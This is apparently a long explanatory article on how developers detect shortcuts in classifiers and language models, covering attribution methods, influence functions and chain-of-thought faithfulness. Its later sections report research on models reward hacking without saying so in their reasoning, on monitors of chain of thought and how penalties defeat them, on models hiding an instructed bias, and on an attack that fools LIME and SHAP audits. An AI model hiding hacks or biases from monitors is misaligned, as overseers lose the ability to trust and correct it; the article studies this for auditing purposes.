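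Bacha and George did not test a patch that was equally common in every class, the kind of control that caused trouble for the other methods. Their maps, too, are gradients with respect to pixels, so they might highlight a conspicuous red square even when the network has learned nothing useful from it. In the sheep experiment, the developer also had test pictures without the square, and the network's errors on them were already a warning. If every available picture of a sheep had the square, there would be no such errors to trace. The developer could still start from a correct prediction and look for the square in the influential training images, but would need some reason to think that the square, and not the sheep, was what those images had in common.

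## Text classifiers: finding the words that decide

A highlighted word is easier to interpret than a bright spot in an image heatmap because the reader can name, delete or replace the word, but must work out what in the bright spot mattered. For example, some film reviews on the site IMDB contain a rating such as 8/10, so a classifier can rely on the number instead of the writing. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trained a classifier on 5,000 IMDB reviews, then edited 100 test reviews that contained a rating. Replacing each rating with its opposite (10 minus the rating) changed 34% of the predictions. Deleting the rating changed only 9%, presumably because the rest of the review usually supported the same prediction. A developer who tried only deletion would have underestimated the model's reliance on ratings.

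This shortcut spans several words, since a "3" reveals little about a film unless "out of 10" follows it. Other shortcuts don't depend on particular words. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first. Models trained for this task tend to answer yes when the sentences share most of their words. They may therefore predict that "The banker is in a tall building" implies "The banker is tall", since every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Whichever words an attribution method highlights, the highlights cannot show that the model relied on the repetition.

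### A protocol with a known answer

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed a protocol for testing whether attribution methods can at least pick out the words of a shortcut. They first choose a type of shortcut, built from made-up tokens that don't occur in the original data. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of one.) In the single-token version, one made-up token, A, means that the label is 0, and another, B, means that it is 1. In the token-in-context version, A and B have these meanings only if a third made-up token is also in the text. In the ordered-pair version, the text contains both A and B, and whichever comes first determines the label.

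Next, they copy some of the real texts, insert the made-up tokens at random positions and set each label according to the shortcut, regardless of what the text originally said. These copies make the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also insert single made-up tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that a model cannot rely on one token alone.

They then train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data. To check that the first model uses the shortcut, they test both on new texts that all contain it. The first should be right almost every time, and the second should do no better than guessing. In their experiments, the models trained on mixed data reached at least 99.7% accuracy and the others 50%. Both kinds did about equally well on ordinary texts.

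Finally, they rank the tokens of each text by attribution score and compare the top of the ranking with the shortcut tokens. If $D$ is the set of test texts, $T_k(x)$ the $k$ highest-scoring tokens of text $x$, and $G(x)$ its $k$ shortcut tokens, the precision at $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|T_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k}.$$

Here $k$ is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others, so a method that always puts only one of the two shortcut tokens in the top two scores 0.5. Bastings and colleagues also report the mean rank, which is how far down the list a reader has to go, on average, to find all the shortcut tokens.

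### The best method depends on the model

They ran the protocol on single sentences from film reviews (a dataset called SST2), on whole IMDB reviews and on Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. For each dataset they used two kinds of network. The LSTM is an older design that reads a text one token at a time. BERT is a larger network that relates all the tokens to one another and has already learned from a large body of text before anyone trains it for the task. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets:

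| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
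| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.79–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

The L2 norm of the gradient scores between 0.87 and 1.00 on BERT but only about 0.5 in most of the LSTM settings, so someone who tested only on BERT would choose it. Gradient times input is perfect on single tokens with the LSTM but reaches only 0.29 to 0.59 with BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have connections that bypass them. LIME is the most consistent method in the table, but it often misses one token of a pair.

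An explanation that highlights only one word of a pair can lead a developer to dismiss a real shortcut. Suppose the classifier relies on A and B appearing together, but the explanation highlights only A. The developer adds A to some texts without B, sees no change in the predictions and concludes that the highlight was a false alarm, even though A does affect predictions when B is also present.

The methods in the first two rows of the table use the same gradient and differ only in how they reduce it to one score per token. Each token enters the network as a list of several hundred numbers, so its gradient $g$ is also a list. One method takes the L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$, and the other takes the mean of the components. For a token with the gradient (3, −3), the norm is about 4.2 and the mean is 0. With BERT, this choice alone makes the difference between near-perfect and poor results.

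The choice of baseline matters as much for Integrated Gradients. On BERT with the single-token shortcut in IMDB reviews, precision was 0.59 when the baseline was all zeros, 0.99 when it was the placeholder BERT uses for a hidden word, and 0.28 when it was the filler that pads short texts to a fixed length. On SST2, the filler gave the highest precision, 0.79.

Some of the failures may be only partial. In the IMDB reviews, gradient times input ranked BERT's single shortcut token first 59% of the time, yet the token's mean rank was 106. In the other 41% of reviews, it must have ranked about 257th on average, which is probably near the bottom of a typical review. The method seems to have given the token a large score with the wrong sign there, so a reader who checked both ends of the ranking might have spotted it. Precision at $k$ also scores each text separately. Even at 0.29, this method's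 worst single-token score, the same strange token would come first in 29 of 100 explanations, and counting the top-ranked tokens would reveal it.

A larger gap in the experiment concerns false alarms, because Bastings and colleagues do not report how the methods rank the made-up tokens in a model that has no reason to use them. Tokens that a model has never seen could still have large gradients, much as a bright watermark received high importance scores in networks trained without it. Each result also comes from a single training run.

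Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) partly fill this gap with a comparison in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to classify film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. They put either the "negative" actor's name or a random name into each of 1,000 positive reviews and compared the scores each method gave the two kinds of name. LIME and a new method of theirs both separated the shortcut name from random names better than Integrated Gradients did. The new method traces the decision back through individual attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words.

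Their shortcuts were also much rarer than those of Bastings and colleagues. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a shortcut name, putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. When 1% did, the model misclassified every review that contained the actor linked to the opposite sentiment. At the 0.3% rate, a developer who read 100 random training reviews would have about a 74% chance of seeing no shortcut name.

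### Attention and rationales

Many text models use attention, which combines the word representations $h_i$ of a text into a single representation $h = \sum_i a_i h_i$. The weights $a_i$ are positive and add up to 1, so they can appear to show how important each word is.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on beer reviews, using the same label reassignment as in their bird experiments. They gave 12,000 reviews random labels, then replaced every article with "the" in reviews labelled positive and with "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

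In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label, and those in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues trained each model 11 times. When the label-dependent articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, so attention could clearly identify them in one training run and not at all in the next. When they were in the second half, they received 12.0%, slightly less than the irrelevant articles in the first half.

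The formula suggests that this happens because the LSTM mixes information from the surrounding words into $h_i$, so the network can attend to "beer" and still receive information about which article came before it.

Rationale models are designed to rule this out. A selector picks some of the words, and a classifier predicts from those words alone, so a word the selector leaves out cannot affect the classifier directly. In the simpler test, almost all of Zhou and colleagues' rationale models selected articles nearly perfectly. The exception tended to select the first few words of a review, along with some articles.

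In the harder test, the models again selected almost only articles, but they sometimes included irrelevant ones and missed deciding ones, especially when Zhou and colleagues trained the selector by reinforcement learning. An irrelevant "the" is more misleading to a developer than an obviously random word, because it looks like part of the pattern. The design guarantees that the prediction depends only on the selected words, but not that every selected word matters.

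*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that the selector can also create a shortcut that was not in the data. Suppose commas and full stops are equally common in good and bad reviews. If the selector picks a comma from every good review and a full stop from every bad one, the classifier can read the label from the punctuation. The rationale would accurately show what the classifier used, but not what the selector used to tell good reviews from bad ones.

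### Patterns in the training examples

Influence rankings are better suited to shortcuts such as word overlap, because a reader can see what several training examples have in common even if no single word stands out. The usual estimate of a training example's influence is

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where $z$ is the training example, $z'$ the test example, $L$ the loss, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The gradients are with respect to the model's weights. Without $H^{-1}$, this is close to the gradient similarity that Bacha and George used for images. A positive value means that removing $z$ from training should make the model less sure of its answer on $z'$.

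The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but neural network training rarely does. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) therefore checked the formula in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* by retraining BERT on an inference task. Removing the 10% of training examples with the highest influence lowered the model's confidence by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it.

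They then examined predictions on HANS, a set of test pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second. In one pair, the model correctly concluded from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" that the secretary encouraged the manager. The most influential training pairs had a high overlap between their two sentences, but none involved managers or the passive voice. One consisted of the sentence "Because you're having fun" twice. This suggests that the model may have reached the correct answer by relying on word overlap rather than the meaning of the sentences.

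To measure this, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to all the training pairs:

$$\text{overlap} = a + bI + cI^2.$$

A large positive $c$ means that the most influential pairs, whether they support or oppose the prediction, have more overlap than the rest. The average $c$ was about 0.0033 on HANS and 0.00065 on 50 ordinary pairs.

However, $c$ was almost the same whether the model had answered yes or no. Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model detected the overlap even when it answered no. It could also mean that test pairs with high overlap produce influential pairs with high overlap whatever the model has learned, which would resemble the problem with heatmaps and watermarks. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without a model trained on data where overlap was uninformative. Han and colleagues call the pattern necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model exploits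 a shortcut.

Reading whole training texts to find a common pattern is also tiring, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues highlighted words inside the influential training examples. Bacha and George later applied this idea to images. Pezeshkpour's group also found a pattern that nobody had deliberately added, in a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When the model made a mistake on a question of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training questions tended to have that form too. Rewording the test questions as "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed.

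They also tested the methods with nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. The shortcuts were neutral adjectives, first names or pronouns planted in film reviews. For each method, the students saw explanations of ten reviews that the model had got wrong, and they could test their guesses by typing new texts. The students identified 3.7% of the planted words from influential examples alone, 31.6% from Integrated Gradients and 47.0% from influential examples with highlighted words.

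The combination helped, but the study was very small and the students still missed more than half of the words. They also knew they were looking for words correlated with sentiment. The method starts from the model's mistakes, which were available because the test reviews broke the correlation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for such a test set the biggest caveat to their approach.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence estimates in a more controlled way. They trained language models similar to GPT-2 with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, so they could check that the models had learned it from those sentences. The top-ranked training examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact. If a developer finds a feature common to the top ten examples, that feature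 may therefore only accompany the real cause.

### UNMASK: proposing shortcuts as small programs

All these methods rely on a person to notice the pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model instead. It shows GPT-4o batches of training texts without labels and asks for surface patterns that the task does not logically require. GPT-4o must write each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, such as one that checks whether the second sentence contains *never*, *no* or *not*. Such a pattern can involve several words, word counts or sentence length.

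On MNLI, a large inference dataset, this produced 625 candidates. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172. The system then kept patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part, and selected the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision. At this point, the patterns were known only to be informative, because the system had not yet run the classifier.

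The next step looks at examples where the cue and the correct label disagree. Let $b(x)=1$ mean that the pattern is present and let $y_k$ be the label that usually goes with it. The system computes

$$P\big(\hat{y}=y_k \;\big|\; b(x)=1,\; y\neq y_k\big)$$

and checks whether it is higher than the corresponding rate without the pattern. If a classifier often answers "contradiction" when the second sentence contains "not" but does not contradict the first, it may be relying on "not". But such sentences could differ in other ways too, so the last step is an intervention test. GPT-4o rewrites the text to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, the program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for $y_k$ drops by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the system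 counts the pattern as one that the classifier relies on.

All ten patterns passed the screening for both BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training. The intervention test confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of "follows from" by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8. The system found the two best-known shortcuts in this task without anyone naming them beforehand.

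The one pattern that failed on both models was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Of the ten patterns, it had the strongest association with its label, and Ravuru and Srivastava present it as proof that a strong association does not guarantee reliance. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. The estimated drop was 7.4 points, about the same as for negation, and the test had only 27 distinct texts, so the model may well use the pattern.

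On film reviews, the test confirmed none of the patterns it could check (five for SST2 and eight for IMDB). All of them were lists of words such as "superb" and "terrible", which are intended features for judging sentiment. Since each rewrite had to preserve the sentiment, GPT-4o presumably replaced such words with others of similar meaning. The result shows that the classifier didn't depend on those particular words, but it may still have relied on sentiment vocabulary in general.

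For online comments labelled for toxicity, the system confirmed all ten of its patterns on both models. Six contained names of social groups, and together they covered all of the eight groups that human annotators had labelled in this dataset except "male" and "female". The largest effect, a drop of about 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Most people would consider an insult a proper reason to call a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide which confirmed patterns are shortcuts.

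A pattern written as a program can also label every example in the dataset, which supplies the missing bias labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used these labels to retrain the last layer of BERT on balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy on the toxicity data, measured on the human-labelled groups, rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand.

The rewrites are less precise than deleting a watermark. When people checked 100 of them, 94 had kept the correct label. GPT-4o often removed several patterns from a text at once, so the measured drop can overstate the effect of any one of them. The programs cannot express shortcuts that depend on topic or writing style, and the system can miss shortcuts that would be easy to program. For example, none of its ten patterns for IMDB involved numerical ratings, although Pezeshkpour and colleagues had reversed about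 a third of the predictions they tested just by changing a rating.

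## Language models' written reasons as evidence

A classifier such as BERT returns only a label, so a developer has to use word scores or edited texts to infer what led to it. A large language model can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If a model tends to refuse loans to people who write informally, reading its reasoning would be the easiest way to find out, and nobody would need to suspect informality beforehand. But this works only if the reasoning mentions the features that changed the answer.

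By 2023, Turpin and colleagues, among others, had intervened on the causes of language models' answers and argued that the models' written reasoning often failed to reflect those causes, as *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) recounts.

Many later experiments use hints, including the one in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The experimenters ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in as few as 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in as few as 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

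In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. These counts may overstate how much the reasoning reveals, because a model can repeat a hint without giving it as a reason for its choice.

A hint is also a conspicuous, deliberately added sentence, and preferences that a model picked up in training may be less likely to appear in its reasoning. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the output was mostly below 0.6. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), a study of gender bias, classified over 27,000 chains of thought and found that the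 logic was about equally sound whether or not the answer was biased, so a coherent argument is little evidence that an answer is unbiased. *A Closer Look* also found that models that accept images mention visual biases less often than textual ones, which suggests that such a model may not mention a hospital tag.

### A search for reasons the model leaves out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, look for what they call unverbalized biases. These are features that systematically change a model's decisions but that its reasoning does not cite as a justification. They use "bias" descriptively, so a person still has to decide whether the feature is a proper basis for the decision. (They tested general-purpose models, so a bias they find need not be a shortcut in the strict sense of a rule that worked on training data for the task.)

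For a feature $c$, take two versions of each input $x$, one that promotes the feature and one that diminishes it. Let $D^+$ be the inputs for which the model accepts only the promoting version, and $D^-$ those for which it accepts only the other. The feature is an unverbalized bias if $D^+$ and $D^-$ differ significantly in size and

$$\frac{1}{|D^+\cup D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^+\cup D^-}V(x)\le 0.3,$$

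where $V(x)$ is 1 if the reasoning for either version cites the feature and 0 if neither does. The sum covers only inputs on which the decision flipped, because those are the evidence that the feature matters.

The pipeline sorts a task's inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 inputs, without seeing the tested model's answers, and proposes features that might influence a decision. It also writes instructions for adding and removing each feature. GPT-4.1-mini then follows the instructions to produce the paired versions, for example by changing "(He/him)" to "(She/her)" after a name on a résumé. GPT-5.2 checks a sample of the pairs for other differences that could affect the decision, and the pipeline drops the feature if more than a quarter of the sampled pairs fail.

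Next, GPT-5-mini reads the tested model's reasoning on the original inputs. If the reasoning cites a feature on more than 30% of those inputs, the pipeline drops that feature too. The remaining features go through the paired test, which starts with 200 inputs and adds more in stages. At each stage, the pipeline drops features that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the flipped decisions and features that have almost no chance of reaching statistical significance.

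The statistical test is McNemar's. Suppose 1,000 pairs of loan applications differ only in the applicant's gender, and the model decides differently on 100 of them. If gender had no effect, those 100 should split about evenly. If the model approves only the woman in 70 pairs and only the man in 30, the approval rates differ by 4 percentage points, and the test statistic is

$$\frac{(70-30)^2}{70+30}=16.$$

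A value this large would occur by chance about six times in 100,000. Because the pipeline tests many features, it divides the usual 5% threshold by the number tested. With 100 features, the threshold would be 1 in 2,000, and this result would still pass.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues gave the models three tasks: deciding whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 inputs), approve a loan (2,500) or admit a student to university (1,500). They tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The pipeline found 52 unverbalized biases, with effects from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Some of the 52 are different ways of testing the same feature, so the table counts models instead:

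| The model favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Racial or ethnic minorities | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Minority religions | 0 | 1 of 7 | 0 |
| Spanish fluency | 1 of 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Good English | 0 | 3 of 7 | 0 |
| Formal writing | 0 | 2 of 7 | 0 |

A feature with a score of zero may still have had an effect. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the reasoning cited it in 79% of responses, so it did not count as unverbalized. The filter removes large, openly stated preferences like this one, which is one reason the remaining effects are small.

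Other researchers, working by hand with the same résumés, had already found the gender and race preferences in hiring. The last three rows are the new discoveries. Spanish fluency raised QwQ-32B's acceptance rate by 4.0 points, although the job description did not mention languages. To test whether any extra language would raise acceptance, Arcuschin and colleagues tried Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. The team suggests that the models may be responding partly to ethnicity. This is plausible but still a guess, because they tested only 200 pairs per language and no result survived the correction for multiple tests.

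One pair of loan applications shows why reading the reasoning would not have exposed these preferences. The applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income inconsistent with his job and possibly fraudulent, and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself. Across all the pairs for this feature, the model cited ethnicity in its reasoning for only 1.7% of flipped decisions.

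The pair is an illustration, not proof that ethnicity caused the difference. The models' answers were partly random, and Arcuschin and colleagues collected only one answer per version, so even identical applications might have received different decisions. The evidence comes from all 1,490 pairs, where the flips mostly went one way. The gender results have further support because the tests favoured women whether they treated the male or the female version as the promoting one.

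A third of the 52 biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which seems to contradict their statistical significance. This is probably because the formula for the intervals assumes two independent groups, which makes the intervals too wide when both versions come from the same application.

### What the search can miss

The pipeline tests only features that o3 proposes. It instructs o3 to imagine what a biased person might use and to pay special attention to protected attributes, so it is not very surprising that o3 proposed gender and race. Its proposals of Spanish fluency and formal writing are better evidence that it can find unexpected features. o3 also bases its proposals on just 30 inputs, and a random sample of that size has about a 55% chance of missing a feature that occurs in 2% of inputs.

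Many proposed features then fail because GPT-4.1-mini cannot edit them cleanly. In the hiring task, this removed 167 of 257 features. An attempt to test age failed because making applicants seem older also gave them more work experience. Résumé length failed because the shorter versions left out accomplishments.

To check the pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to favour or reject certain applicants. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 that it was told to state. But the instructions were extreme ("always approve", "always reject"). The features also came from the pipeline's own list, so the experiment tests the later steps but not whether o3 would have thought of those features. Results varied between runs as well, and in five runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, the pipeline found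 a gender bias every time but an ethnicity bias only twice.

The definition creates another gap, because a model counts as having cited a feature even if it dismisses that feature as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' likely ethnicity, and in loan decisions it sometimes added that this was irrelevant. It had no unverbalized biases in admissions, but Arcuschin and colleagues note that the underlying biases still exist. An auditor who wants to know whether ethnicity changes Grok's decisions should use the paired test without the filter.

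### When training penalises the reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google estimated this effect by analysing an existing training run, discussed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In that run, a penalty for reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task as intended) accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning.

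Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes one small training run that applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, open discussion of hacks, measured by the frequency of related words, fell by 61%. Meanwhile, features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who read only the reasoning would have missed this and thought the penalty was working. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions. The run was not part of any production model's training.

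The change makes reasoning that doesn't mention hacking weaker evidence that a solution is honest. Suppose that a fifth of all solutions are hacks, and that the reasoning behind honest solutions never mentions hacking. If the share of hacks that go unmentioned rises from 11.2% to 36.4%, the chance that a solution whose reasoning mentions no hack is a hack rises from 2.7% to 8.3%.

This argument also applies to explanations that aren't written in language. If a developer trained the pneumonia network until its heatmaps no longer highlighted the hospital tag, the network might have stopped using the tag or learned to use it in a way that the heatmap does not show. Training rewards both outcomes equally, so a clean heatmap would no longer be good evidence that the network ignores the tag. An explanation is better evidence if nobody has trained the model to make it look acceptable.

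### How much unpenalised reasoning reveals

At the start of Google's run, the reasoning mentioned almost nine in ten hacks. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 with a similarly encouraging result. Monitors had to catch a model that ended tests early so that it would seem to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. But when OpenAI penalised another model's reasoning, that model still cheated, though less often, and its reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) accepts that some misbehaviour will escape notice, but recommends monitoring the reasoning alongside other safety methods.

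Arcuschin and colleagues' results partly support this view. Of the 152 features they tested on QwQ-32B's loan decisions, the reasoning often cited 53 on the original applications and another 71 when the decision flipped. Of the remaining 28, 25 had no significant effect and three were unverbalized biases. (Elsewhere the paper describes 96 of 99 significant features as cited, but the 96 seem to include the 25 without a significant effect.) Many of the cited features were presumably ordinary lending criteria, such as income. The three unverbalized biases concerned gender and ethnicity, which an auditor would particularly want to know about.

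A model may also give a reason in one response and omit it in another. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this by sampling the reasoning repeatedly and checking whether any sample mentions the hint. With 16 samples and a hint from a professor, the share of cases with at least one mention rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. Some increase is inevitable with more samples. If each had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be 89%. For two other kinds of hint, extra samples hardly helped, so repeated sampling does not always reveal the reason. It is still an easy way to look for unknown shortcuts, because a single mention gives the developer something to test by editing the input.

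The case for reading models' reasoning also depends on models being unable to control what they write there. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over their reasoning. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has strong control. Arcuschin and colleagues also found an exception in an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They told it to answer political questions as a Democrat or a Republican, and its reasoning often mentioned the assigned identity. When they also told it to hide the identity, the mentions disappeared, but the identity affected its answers at least as much as before.

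The outlook has worsened since March. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how well models perform without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control its content. Better base models and some architecture changes improve performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are already weakening. Developers therefore cannot assume that written reasoning which revealed a shortcut in one model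 will do so in its successor, even if they never penalise that reasoning.

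## Tabular models: named columns, correlated features and proxies

Every input to a loan model that reads tabular data has a name, although the model writes no reasoning to check. A chart can therefore list "age" or "hours worked", whereas a heatmap highlights part of an image. Each column also means the same thing in every row, so a developer can average the absolute SHAP values over thousands of applicants and rank the columns for the whole model. A reviewer can then check a list of 30 names for anything suspicious in a few minutes.

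Column names help only if the reader knows where the columns come from. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 92 published models that predict events during a hospital stay, such as death, from a public database of patient records. Of these, 37 used diagnostic billing codes from the same stay as inputs, although staff finalise those codes only after discharge. This is target leakage, meaning an input carries information about the outcome that nobody would have when making the prediction. The codes had plain names, and the database's documentation warns against using them this way.

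### Two nearly identical columns

Even someone who understands every column can misread a ranking when columns overlap. Suppose a credit model has one column for an applicant's monthly salary, $x_1$, and one for monthly deposits into their bank account, $x_2$. Both are in standard deviations from the average, and their correlation is 0.95. Here are three models that training might produce, with outputs in points above or below the average score:

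$$\text{A: } 20x_1 \qquad\quad \text{B: } 10x_1 + 10x_2 \qquad\quad \text{C: } 30x_1 - 10x_2$$

A and B are hard to tell apart on ordinary applicants because their scores typically differ by about 3 points, while the scores have a standard deviation of about 20.

The marginal and conditional versions of SHAP differ in the value they give to knowing only the columns in a set $S$:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

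Here $x_S$ stands for the applicant's known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing ones. Only the conditional version accounts for how the columns are related.

Take an applicant who is two standard deviations above average in both columns, so that every model gives 40 points. Under model A, someone who knew only the deposits would expect a salary of $0.95 \times 2 = 1.9$ and therefore a score of 38. With conditional removal, deposits contribute 38 points if they come first and nothing if they come after the salary, so their Shapley value is 19. The same calculation for each model gives these values:

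| Model | Marginal: salary | Marginal: deposits | Conditional: salary | Conditional: deposits | Score if deposits were only average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 60 | −20 | 22 | 18 | 60 |

As with the exact copy earlier, only conditional removal credits the column that model A never uses. A developer might care because, as the last column of the table shows, the three models would treat an applicant with a high salary and average deposits very differently, such as someone who has most of their salary paid into another bank. The marginal values clearly differ between the models, whereas the conditional values are nearly the same for all three.

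Marginal values can also mislead, because they depend on the background data, the rows that supply the missing values. If the background contained only applicants with salaries two standard deviations above average, the salary's value under model A would fall from 40 to 0. *RelShap* (2026) cites earlier work in which manipulated or heavily skewed background data substantially distorted SHAP values.

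Controlled benchmarks of LIME and SHAP on correlated columns are scarce. One of the closer examples is an audit of SHAP alone in *AquaSense-ICS*, a water-quality monitoring dataset (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026). Its first release had eight original columns and 20 altered copies of four of them, made by changes such as adding noise or rescaling. With a version of SHAP that uses the paths of training rows through the decision trees, air temperature scored 0.116, dissolved solids 0.085 and a rescaled copy of temperature 0.061. With the marginal version, the copy scored 0.087 and ranked above dissolved solids. When the team repeated the analysis without computer-generated rows, the copy ranked first and the original temperature column third.

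The group totals were much steadier. Temperature and its copies together received 50% of the importance in the first analysis and 52% in the second. A developer can therefore get a more reliable ranking by adding up the scores of related columns. Deciding which columns to group is easy for deliberate copies but takes some judgement for salary and deposits.

The way a column is encoded can also change its importance rank. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues, 2025) found that sorting age into bands or encoding race differently can change SHAP importance enough to hide discrimination. For example, suppose race had an importance of 10 as a single column. If an analyst split it into five yes-or-no columns and the importance divided evenly among them, each would score 2 and rank below an income column with a score of 6.

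### Rows that no applicant would have

Marginal removal runs the model on invented rows. In the credit example, the gap between an applicant's salary and deposits has a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the applicant's salary is 2 and the deposits come from a random other person, the average gap is 2, more than six times that standard deviation. A linear model's response to each feature is the same on these rows as on real ones. But a neural network or a large set of decision trees was not trained on such rows, so its output on them may have little to do with how it treats real applicants.

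A dishonest developer can exploit this. In an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019, the model learns to recognise the artificial rows that LIME or SHAP creates. It uses a protected attribute such as race for real people but switches to a harmless column for artificial rows, so the harmless column appears at the top of the explanation.

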